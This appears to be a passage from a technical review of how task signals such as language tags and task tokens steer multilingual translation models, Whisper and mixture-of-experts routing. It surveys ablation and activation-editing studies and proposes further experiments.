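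Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* that the quality of zero-shot translation depends on where the tag goes. They got the best results by leaving out the source-language tag and putting the target-language tag in the encoder. Other arrangements scored up to 8 points lower on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

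*LCS* (2024) instead recommends, for its own method, putting the source tag in the encoder and the target tag in the decoder. Leaving out the decoder's tag lowered zero-shot scores by 0.17 BLEU on one dataset and 3.00 on another. LCS also adds a target-language vector to the encoder's token representations, so both designs give the encoder information about the target language while it processes the source sentence.

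These comparisons show which arrangement works best in training. They do not show how a finished model uses its tag.

### Output in the wrong language

Researchers call output in the wrong language the off-target problem. For example, a model trained only on pairs that include English might translate a German sentence into English when the tag specifies Korean.

One proposed cause is that the source tokens draw attention away from the tag, which weakens its influence. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) adopts this explanation from earlier work. In the earlier notation, this means that $\lambda$ is small. If every token had the same attention score, a tag in front of 20 source tokens would receive 1/21 of the attention, or about 5%.

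However, a small share of attention does not always lead to the wrong language. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) measured cross-attention in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Across four African languages, the language tags received 1.5–2.0% of cross-attention, while the end-of-sentence token received 78–87%. Yet the 2025 paper reports that wrong-language output from NLLB models was close to zero in the 24 languages it tested. Cross-attention measurements also miss part of the language signal, because NLLB-200's decoder starts with its own target-language token, which it processes through self-attention.

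### Registers in the target language

The 2025 paper's remedy is to stop the output from attending directly to the source sentence. Its model is a decoder-only transformer, which processes source and output as one sequence. The method inserts artificial tokens called registers between the source and the output, one for each source token and one for the target-language tag. Every register starts as a copy of that tag.

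The attention mask lets registers attend to the source and to each other. Output tokens can attend to the registers and earlier output tokens, but not to the source. All source information therefore reaches the output through positions that began as the target-language tag.

The paper trained 24-layer models on 80 translation directions, all into or out of English, and tested them on all 1,640 directions among 41 languages. The score is the average over all directions on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits every language into tokens in the same way:

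| Model | Output in the wrong language | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | 26.69% | 9.69 |
| Decoder-only | 19.01% | 10.82 |
| Decoder-only with registers, ordinary mask | 34.22% | 8.91 |
| Decoder-only with registers and the new mask | 3.65% | 13.12 |

Dilution alone does not easily explain the third row. With equal attention scores, 21 registers would raise the combined attention share of the tag and its copies from about 5% to 22/42, or 52%. But without the new mask, the registers made wrong-language output much more common. The paper's explanation is that the model kept relying on the source tokens as long as it could attend to them. Blocking direct attention to the source tokens seems to have mattered more than repeating the tag.

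The registers also carry the meaning of individual source words. The paper compares translations of two German sentences. One expresses "open" with the single verb "öffne", and the other uses the split verb "mache … auf". When the model wrote "open", it attended most to the register for "öffne" in the first sentence, and to those for "mache" and "auf" in the second. In the last layer, the registers formed separate clusters for different translation directions.

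This method controls which positions information passes through, not which heads or neurons process it, so its success is not evidence of internal routing.

### Editing the language signal in Whisper

If the user does not specify a language, Whisper produces its own task token: the decoder first outputs a language token, then generates the transcript with that token as part of its input. The encoder could therefore affect the language of the transcript in two ways, through the choice of token or directly through the encoded audio.

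In October 2026, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, separated these two paths in Whisper large-v3. They first averaged the encoder's activations over recordings in each of 16 languages. The averages differ along at most 15 directions, which together form what they call the language subspace. They then took recordings in a language A and edited each activation *h* towards the average $c_B$ of another language B:

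$$h \leftarrow h - \text{proj}(h) + \text{proj}(c_B)$$

Here proj keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the language subspace, so the edit leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. They applied the edit to every audio frame in the last 11 of the encoder's 32 blocks. This is close to the kind of patch recommended in the previous section, one that changes the task signal and keeps the content.

Without the edit, Whisper gave the correct language token an average probability of 0.963. The table shows the average changes over 14 languages. The last column is the change in a language detector's confidence that the transcript is in B:

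| Edit | Probability of A's token | Probability of B's token | Transcript in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards B | −0.447 | +0.201 | +0.221 |
| Towards a third language | −0.449 | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Towards the average of all 16 | −0.276 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Random subspace of the same size | −0.013 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

After the edit towards B, Whisper predicted B's token for 28% of the recordings, and in those cases it produced the transcript in B. Some transcripts were translations, while others spelled the sounds of A in B's script. The controls make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, since only the edit towards B made B noticeably more likely.

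The language subspace clearly influences the choice of token, but Yanuka and colleagues' conclusion that it determines the token is a little strong, since the edit produced the intended token in 28% of cases. B gained less than half of the probability that A lost, so the edit often weakened the original language without establishing the new one. Other information in the encoder or decoder may also contribute to the choice.

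### The path from encoder to token to transcript

Yanuka and colleagues then kept the edit towards B but gave the decoder the correct token for A. The transcript stayed in A, and the character error rate rose by only 0.02. If that 0.02 is an average over all the recordings, and the whole increase came from the 28% that had switched to B, the rise among those would be about 0.07.

In this experiment, altering the encoder's language signal had little effect on the transcript when the researchers fixed the token. The edit therefore affected the transcript almost entirely by influencing the decoder's choice of token, which set the transcript's language.

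They did not report the reverse test, in which the encoder stays unedited and the decoder receives B's token. The result could be less clear-cut, because the token would conflict with a strong signal for A.

In at least one speech model, the language signal affects the output without a language token. PhoneticXeus, which transcribes speech into phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words), has no such token and received no language labels in training. When Yanuka and colleagues made the same kind of edit in its encoder, the model lost about 86% of its normal accuracy on phonemes that the target language lacks, but only about 20% on phonemes that both languages share.

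Whisper's decoder picks one language token for the whole recording, which causes errors when the recording contains two languages. Yanuka and colleagues joined a clip in one language to a clip in another and found a word error rate of 54%, compared with 15% when both clips were in the same language. Nearly all of the increase came from the half that was not in the chosen language, and in 218 of 286 recordings Whisper produced no text for that half. The encoder still distinguished the two languages, since a classifier trained on its activations identified the correct language for most of both halves.

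### What the token does in Whisper's decoder

Yanuka and colleagues edited only Whisper's encoder and supplied the token as an ordinary input. Their results therefore don't show whether the token changes which decoder heads contribute to the transcript or only supplies data to the same heads.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, tested individual parts of Whisper's decoder to find out why it sometimes repeats itself endlessly. They used 102 recordings prone to this fault. Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 with activations from a normal recording fixed 76% of cases, and doing the same in layer 18 fixed another 13%. Targeting only one of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. Interventions on self-attention and feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect.

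These heads may have nothing to do with the choice of language. Self-attention would be a better place to look, even though it didn't affect repetition, because it is the only step that can pass information from the language token to later decoder positions. A researcher could mask the token from those positions at different layers and see when the transcript is no longer in the specified language.

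A researcher could look for internal routing by disabling Whisper's decoder heads one at a time while it either transcribes a French recording or translates the same recording into English. Whisper was trained on both tasks, and the French language token would be the same in each. If some heads mattered only for transcription and others only for translation, that would be good evidence that the task token changes which heads contribute.

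### Searching for heads by language

Researchers have done more work on individual heads in text models. In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) ranked the heads of a model that translated several languages into one by importance. The most important heads were very similar for every language pair, and removing nearly a third of the less important heads did not greatly reduce quality. But the target language never changed, so this experiment could not find heads that respond to a target-language signal.

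*Focusing on Language* (2025) ranked heads in three large language models using Wikipedia text in different languages. For each language, a small subset of heads, mostly in the lower layers, had far more influence than the rest. Changing the language also changed all the text, so the differences between rankings could come from the content as well as from any signal about which language to write.

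### Language heads and translation heads

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) kept the source sentence the same and changed what the prompt implied about the task. They studied large language models, which get the target language from the prompt rather than from one dedicated token. To find the relevant heads, they used prompts with five example translations and a new sentence but no instruction, so the language signal was spread over many tokens.

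The researchers made two altered versions of each prompt. In one, the example translations had the right meaning but were in a mixture of wrong languages. In the other, they were in the right language but were unrelated to the source sentences. They then replaced one head's output in the altered run with its average output on normal prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token. They called a head a language head if this raised the probability on the first kind of prompt, and a translation head if it did so on the second.

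Only five to ten heads stood out, and they were largely the same across 20 translation directions. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one). This means that about 23% of each group also belongs to the other, compared with about 5% for two random groups of this size. The groups are therefore mostly separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

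Lasnier and colleagues then gave the model an ordinary translation instruction and set the outputs of selected heads to zero. The results depended on the direction of translation:

| Heads set to zero | From English into another language | From another language into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | quality collapses, with several languages in one sentence | quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
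| Translation heads | quality declines gradually, with repeated source text and poor translations | quality falls sharply, and the output stays in English |

Zeroing 1% of the language heads stopped the model from writing in the target language when it translated from English. Zeroing random sets of heads did not have the same effect. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to English because English dominates its training data, and that overriding this default requires the language heads.

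The table closely resembles a double dissociation, although both ablations reduced quality in both directions. The dissociation is between choosing a language and preserving meaning, which are two parts of every translation rather than separate tasks.

The language heads mattered much more for other target languages than for English, which is some evidence of internal routing. But the source text differed as well. Every direction in the study had English on one side, so the source was English only when the target was another language. A cleaner test would translate the same French sentences into both English and German.

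For the other target languages, the evidence suggests that the same few heads carry the target language as data, much as the single adding circuit in the earlier example carried the number to add. The outputs of the top language head were usually similar only when the target language was the same. When Lasnier and colleagues converted this head's output in Gemma-3-4B into words, the vector for French gave "French", "Quebec" and "France", and the one for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya".

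The researchers could also use these vectors to make the model translate without instructions or examples. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads produced translations roughly as good as those from an explicit instruction. Adding only one set worked much less well. Translation vectors from one language pair usually worked for another, so they seem to represent the task of translating independently of the language.

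### Translation heads that other tasks use

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (September 2026) instead hypothesise that language models translate by converting the source sentence into general features that they also use for other tasks, then writing the target sentence from those features. They looked for the attention heads involved in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B.

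They kept a correct translation *r* fixed and changed the source sentence in the prompt. Their measure *M* was how much more probable *r* was after the matching source sentence than after a different one. They estimated each head's effect as

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{match}} - z_{\text{other}})$$

where the two *z* terms are the head's activations with the matching sentence and with the other one. The gradient $\nabla_z M$ estimates how strongly *M* responds to a change in the activation. Many of the top heads were the same for all 56 pairs of languages.

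Brinton and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top ten heads for each target language with averages, which is gentler than setting them to zero. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they ablated random heads from the same layers. Ablating the top heads also made the models worse at separating right from wrong answers in GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages, and did so more than ablating random heads.

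The effect on MultiBLiMP, a test of grammar, was smaller. Brinton and colleagues mention this in a footnote and acknowledge that the heads are not completely general. This weakens their claim that the heads strongly affect grammatical output in a single language.

The replacement values, which the paper describes as averages over translation prompts, could also explain some of the damage on the knowledge test. If the researchers used the same averages for multiple-choice questions, they may have inserted misleading information about translation as well as removing useful information. Random heads received the same treatment, but their averages probably contained less translation-specific information.

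Their other evidence doesn't depend on ablation. They modeled Llama's BLEU scores as the sum of a term for the source language and a term for the target language, using GlobalMMLU accuracy to measure ability in each. This formula explained 73.9% of the variation in scores, and a further term for the combination of the two raised that only to 74.1%. Training Llama on text that was mostly in Xhosa, with no translations, raised its Xhosa-to-English score from 16.84 to 24.81, compared with 24.88 after training on translated sentence pairs. In a smaller Aya model, training on text without translations gave 73% of the improvement that sentence pairs gave.

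Both results make a separate mechanism for each language pair less plausible. But they concern outputs, so they can't show which heads the models share between tasks.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies don't conflict. Lasnier and colleagues measured only translation in their ablations, so they didn't test whether translation heads also do other things. Their result separates choosing a language from preserving meaning, and a head that specialises in meaning during translation could easily also help the model answer questions.

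The studies also probably found different heads. In Brinton and colleagues' comparison, the source and target languages stayed the same and only the sentence changed. A head that encoded only the target language would have the same activation in both runs, so $z_{\text{match}} - z_{\text{other}}$ and the head's estimated effect would both be zero, and their method couldn't detect it.

Even the heads that both studies connect with translation may have different functions. Lasnier and colleagues held the sentence to be translated fixed and varied whether the examples showed translation, which identifies heads that carry the instruction to preserve meaning. Brinton and colleagues held the examples fixed and varied the sentence, which identifies heads that carry its content. We expect content heads to be useful in other tasks, since a model also has to understand a question to answer it.

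Lasnier and colleagues' comparison with earlier work shows how much the method can affect which heads a study finds. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used prompts with altered instructions or no mention of the target language to identify the heads in Llama-2-7B that were important for translating single words from English to Chinese. Under Lasnier and colleagues' method, four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads were language heads, but their most important head had almost no effect. The heads that Liu and colleagues linked in 2026 to matching words between source and translation did not appear in either group.

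The studies also used different measures. BLEU falls when a translation is inaccurate or in the wrong language, so Brinton and colleagues' scores don't show which happened. Lasnier and colleagues measured the language of the output separately, but they did not test knowledge or grammar.

To compare the three groups of heads directly, a researcher would find them all in one model and replace them with the same kind of average. For each group, they would measure the language of the output, the accuracy of the translation, and performance on questions in a single language. If ablating the language heads harmed question answering as much as the choice of language, the case for specialised language heads would be much weaker.

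## Expert selection in mixture-of-experts models

In a dense network, researchers have to infer from ablations which heads and neurons a task uses. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, they can also record which experts run. Such a record can show that two tasks use different experts, but not, by itself, that the task token caused the difference or that the difference affects the output.

### How a task signal changes the router's scores

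A router multiplies the vector *x* at a position by a learned matrix, which gives one score for each expert. The *k* experts with the highest scores run, and a softmax over their scores determines how much each contributes. With $w_j$ for expert *j*'s row of the matrix and $f_j$ for its feed-forward network,

$$r_j = w_j \cdot x, \qquad S = \text{top-}k(r), \qquad g_j = \frac{\exp(r_j)}{\sum_{m \in S} \exp(r_m)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\, f_j(x)$$

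*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) uses this formula for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that runs 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. Some models apply the softmax before selecting experts, but this doesn't change the selection.

Suppose *x* is the sum of a content part *c* and a task signal *u*. Then

$$r_j = w_j \cdot c + w_j \cdot u$$

so the task signal simply adds an amount to each expert's score. Here is an example with four experts and *k* = 2:

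| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| With task A's signal | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| With task B's signal | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 and 3 |

Switching from A to B replaces expert 2 with expert 3 and lowers expert 1's weight from 0.65 to 0.48. At another position, where the content scores are 4, 3, 0.5 and 0.2, the router selects experts 1 and 2 under either signal. A task token can therefore change which experts are selected for one word but not for another.

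A task signal $u$ has no effect on the router if $w_j \cdot u$ is the same for every expert $j$, because the experts' ranking and weights then don't change. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use the linearity of the router's scores to split each vector into a part that can affect those scores and a part that can't. With 128 experts, the first part has at most 128 dimensions, while the full vector usually has thousands.

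The part of the hidden state that a router cannot read can still affect expert choice in the next layer, because attention and the selected experts may convert it into a form the next router can read. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the next layer's top expert in six MoE models. The classifiers were right about 65–75% of the time from the unreadable part, but only about 35% of the time from the readable part. A researcher therefore has to check every layer before concluding that a task token does not affect expert choice.

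Ye and colleagues also found that information about a text's language lies mostly in the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. A target-language token might therefore have little effect on expert choice in those layers. But they studied the language of the text itself, and a model may represent the language it has been asked to write in differently.

### Routers that receive the task number

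*A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes designs with fixed routing, in which a task ID determines the experts. Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MoTE*, built a video-language model this way from a language model with about a billion parameters. They replaced each feed-forward block with five task experts and a shared expert that always runs. For task *t*, leaving out normalisation and scaling factors, a layer computes

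$$h \leftarrow h + F_{\text{shared}}(h) + F_t(h)$$

Some models assign each task number its own expert without comparing scores, so changing the task number always changes the expert. Others, such as the vision model M³ViT, give the task as an extra input to a learned router, which selects the experts.

Ali and colleagues tested the model on five tasks from COIN, a collection of instructional videos. The tasks include naming the current step and predicting the steps that follow. They compared four ways of using the same set of experts:

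| How the model uses its task experts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The task number selects one | 62.9% |
| A learned router selects one for the whole sample | 62.1% |
| All five are active | 61.5% |
| A learned router selects one for each token | 61.4% |

Selecting experts by task number beat token-level routing by 1.5 points. A learned router that chose experts once per sample, without the task as an input, achieved 0.7 points of that gain. The differences are small and each design has only one score, so the order of the lower three may not be meaningful. The task number helped most in predicting a procedure's remaining steps when the model was given the overall goal, where accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 51.5% with all experts active.

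These results suggest that reserving an expert for each task is useful, at least for this model and these videos. They provide little evidence about mechanism, because each score comes from a separately trained model. The token-level model may also have learned to use different experts for different tasks, which its accuracy would not show.

The five task experts all started as copies of the same feed-forward block, and the comparison doesn't show how different they became, either. To find out, a researcher could run one task's video and written prompt through another task's expert. If accuracy hardly fell, the experts would be largely interchangeable, even though the model used a different one for each task.

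Romero, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE*, isolated the value of separate experts a little better. They trained models that turn text into vectors for search, classification and clustering. Two of the models received the same task prefixes, such as "search query:", but only one also used the prefix to select an expert. Compared with a model without prefixes, prefixes alone raised the retrieval score by 3.27 points, and prefixes with task experts raised it by 5.21. For clustering, the changes were +0.14 and −0.06. Task experts therefore added 1.94 points beyond the prefixes for retrieval but gave no gain for clustering. The model with experts also stores more parameters, although it uses no more per input.

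Accuracy does not always show whether a learned router does what its designers intended. In *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers*, Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-stream network (not an MoE model) with a gate meant to give important tokens more processing. The network reached 68.85% accuracy on yes-or-no questions with a gate that started from a list of function words, and 69.20% with one that learned only from context. With the contextual gate, masking the tokens ranked most important lowered the model's confidence about twelve times as much as masking those ranked least important. With the other gate, the difference was not significant.

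### Routing signatures in OLMoE

*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, from March 2026, looked for differences in expert choice between tasks in OLMoE, an open language model whose router never receives a task number. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. The study used 20 prompts each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. It recorded the expert choices for each prompt and for the 32 tokens the model generated in response.

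A prompt's routing signature is the share of choices that went to each expert in each layer. If $A_{\ell,j}$ is the number of times that layer $\ell$ selected expert *j*,

$$s_{\ell,j} = \frac{A_{\ell,j}}{\sum_m A_{\ell,m}}$$

With 16 layers of 64 experts each, the signature has 1,024 numbers. The study measured the similarity of two prompts as the cosine between their signatures in each layer, averaged over layers. The result is 1 if the prompts used the experts in the same proportions and 0 if they shared no experts.

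The average similarity was 0.84 for prompts in the same category and 0.62 for prompts in different categories. A linear classifier given only the signatures identified the category 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The categories differed most around layer 13.

The study compared these similarities with two baselines. One shuffled the expert assignments within each layer, which preserves the number of active experts but destroys any pattern. The other simulated a router that picks experts uniformly at random. The second baseline is needed because developers usually train MoE models to spread tokens evenly, and even use makes all signatures look alike. Its similarity fell between the two measured values, so signatures of prompts from different categories were less alike than random selection would produce.

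However, the random baseline depends on the length of the text. If a router picks 8 of 64 experts at random for each of *T* tokens, the expected similarity between two texts is roughly $T/(T+7)$, or 0.82 for 32 tokens and 0.93 for 100. On longer texts, the similarity between prompts from the same category might therefore not exceed the baseline. The gap between 0.84 and 0.62 is more convincing.

The study's stated limitations are that it covers one model and doesn't intervene on the experts. OLMoE may also be a favourable case. According to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), OLMoE shows clearer routing by domain and vocabulary than Mixtral, another MoE model, whose developers reported limited specialisation by domain.

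The prompts have no task token and differ in vocabulary as well as in task, which is a more serious problem for our purposes. The generated text makes this worse, because 32 tokens of program code and 32 tokens of a story contain different words. Some of the difference in routing could therefore result from the generated text rather than cause it. A useful control would be a classifier given only which words occurred. If it also reached 92.5%, the signatures would be weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

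The study also argues that if two tasks produce different distributions of internal vectors, their expert choices must differ too. This doesn't follow, since the vectors may differ only in directions that don't affect the routers' outputs.

### Token identity as a rival explanation

*OpenMoE* (2024) reported that expert choice in its own models depended mainly on which token was being processed and little on its context, a pattern it called "context-independent routing". In the extreme case, where every word always went to the same experts, code and stories would have different routing patterns simply because their vocabularies differ.

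*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a more general version of this objection. Because the router is linear, positions with similar vectors get similar scores, so experts can look specialised simply because related texts have similar vectors. Task tokens could still affect expert choice under this explanation, since a task token can make the vectors for the same content less similar. But the fact that different tasks use different experts does not by itself show that the model has experts for those tasks.

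Later evidence suggests that token identity matters most near the input. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) tested OpenMoE's claim layer by layer and found that token identity dominated in the input layers but the claim failed in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that those in Python type annotations, those that introduce something and those in clock times went through visibly different sequences of experts. In the model studied in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts for the word "bank" differed between river and finance contexts.

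Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that both vocabulary and domain influence which neurons inside the experts contribute most to a text. They ranked these neurons in six models by their contribution to texts in domains such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15–24% between domains. Tokens that occur in every domain accounted for part of the overlap between domains. But most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained when they compared only those tokens, so vocabulary can't fully explain it.

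They also compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended generation in the same subject, which is closer to a difference between tasks. The overlap averaged 35% between formats, compared with 61–67% within the same format. The wording of the input still changed along with the format, so this comparison doesn't isolate a task signal either.

A single expert rarely corresponds to a whole task. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives OLMoE's experts much narrower labels, such as tokens in legal citations or newlines in code comments. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that one expert often covers several unrelated concepts. A task token is therefore more likely to change the combination of active experts than to activate a single expert dedicated to a task such as translation.

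The token-identity results also affect how to measure the effect of a swap. A swap puts a different token at the task position, which alone may change the experts selected there. The content positions are more informative because their tokens stay the same.

### A model with one expert per task

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* proves that an MoE transformer can, in principle, have a separate expert for every task. Each task is a set of facts expressed in sentence templates. One task might contain "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain", and another "Hindi is spoken widely in India". The model has one layer with two attention heads, and its router selects one expert at each position.

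As described earlier, one head's output depends only on the template and the current position in it, and the other's depends only on the subject, such as "Paris". The router uses only the first head's output. The proof makes the vectors for different templates and positions linearly independent, so a linear router can give the highest score to the right task's expert, which then looks up the answer. For a task with $|T|$ templates of at most *L* words and fewer than *N* facts, the expert needs at most $L|T| + N$ neurons, however many other tasks the model performs.

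The proof, at least as outlined, seems to require that the template be identifiable from the words so far. Both example templates start with a subject followed by "is". A head that ignores the subject can't distinguish "Paris is" from "Hindi is", so the router would have to send both to the same expert. A task token at the start of the sentence would remove the ambiguity.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. The paper also trained one-layer models on 50 tasks built from Wikidata facts, with five templates and 200 pairs of entities for each. Training on next-word prediction alone gave diffuse routing, with no clear match between tasks and experts. Adding the usual penalty for uneven expert use didn't change this. A clear match appeared only when the training loss directly rewarded the router for choosing the assigned expert:

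$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{tok}}} \sum_{i} \log p_i(e_i)$$

Here $N_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $p_i(e_i)$ is the probability the router gives the assigned expert at token *i*. All three kinds of model had similar accuracy. So in these experiments, models could learn task-specific experts but didn't need them to do the tasks, and ordinary training didn't produce them.

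### Forcing the original expert choices

To connect expert choices with outputs, a researcher could combine a task-token swap with control over the routers. The procedure has three runs on the same content:

1. Run the model with task token A and record the selected experts, $S_A$, at every layer and position.
2. Swap in token B, and record the new experts, $S_B$, and the new output.
3. Keep token B, but force the model to use $S_A$.

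If the change in experts carries the effect of the swap, the third run should bring back task A's answer. Let $m(t, S)$ be the logit of task A's answer minus the logit of task B's answer when the model receives token *t* and uses experts *S*. The restored fraction is

$$R = \frac{m(B, S_A) - m(B, S_B)}{m(A, S_A) - m(B, S_B)}$$

If *m* is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and −2 in the third, then *R* is 1/6, and most of the token's effect doesn't depend on which experts run. The task signal could reach the output through attention, or through the inputs to experts that both tasks use. An *R* near 1 would mean that the task affects the output mainly through expert choice. The reverse run, with token A and experts $S_B$, tests whether changing the experts is enough to produce task B's answer.

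The method used to force the choice of experts can also affect their weights. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) raises the scores of chosen experts just above the highest original score, lowers those of excluded experts just below the lowest, and lets the model recalculate the weights. If a researcher did this for all *k* experts, they would have equal scores and therefore equal weights, which would erase the router's preferences among them. Imposing the set $S_A$ directly and calculating the weights from the unaltered scores would avoid this. Also imposing the weights recorded in the first run would test the whole routing decision, not just the choice of experts.

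Forcing the model to use particular experts could also disrupt it, because those experts receive inputs meant for a different combination of experts. As a control, the researcher can replace the same number of experts at random. As with activation patching in dense models, the result would be most convincing if the intervention restores one specific answer.

No study appears to have run this whole experiment with a task token. Athmaram and colleagues come closest with a version of the reverse run. They left the text unchanged and made Qwen3-30B-A3B process a colon from a Python type annotation with experts typical of clock times. In each of 32 layers, they added 8 to the score of one target expert and let the router choose the other seven. They kept doing this as the model continued the text, and the share of digits in its output rose from 9% to 79%. When they promoted random experts instead,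 the share was 2%.

This is good evidence that expert choice can affect what a model writes, but adding 8 to an expert's score also makes that expert unusually influential. The top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, and the intervention raised this to about 0.96. In a separate test, Athmaram and colleagues varied the weight of an expert associated with religious words. At 0.42, the expert made religious words 3.45 times as likely as normal, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts never raised the probability above normal, so the expert's identity mattered as well as its weight.

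The effect on the generated text also depended on which experts were promoted. Promoting experts associated with money made money words 3.6 times as likely as promoting random experts did, but the model wrote hardly any more of them. Promoting the clock-time experts may have changed the text more because each digit makes another digit more likely. Even when they were promoted for only the first four generated tokens, the output was still 60% digits. A task-token experiment should therefore score the first answer token separately, because the model's own output can reinforce the change in later tokens.

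In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 at the last position of multiple-choice questions. They compared letting the other layers choose new experts in response with making later layers keep their original experts, though the weights on those experts could still change. With the later choices fixed, the average size of the effect on the answer scores was 91% of its size with free choices in Qwen and 93% in Gemma, so changes in later expert choices accounted for little of the average effect. This result doesn't predict *R* for a task token, because a task token can alter the input to every expert at every content position.

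A large change in expert choice may also matter for some tasks and not others. *eMoE* (2025) tested two models by sending tokens to the wrong experts. On classification and comparison tasks, the outputs stayed more than 90% similar to the originals even when every token went to the wrong experts. On summarisation, similarity fell below 80% even when half the layers still routed correctly. *R* could therefore be close to zero on a task like classification, even if a swap changed most of the expert choices.
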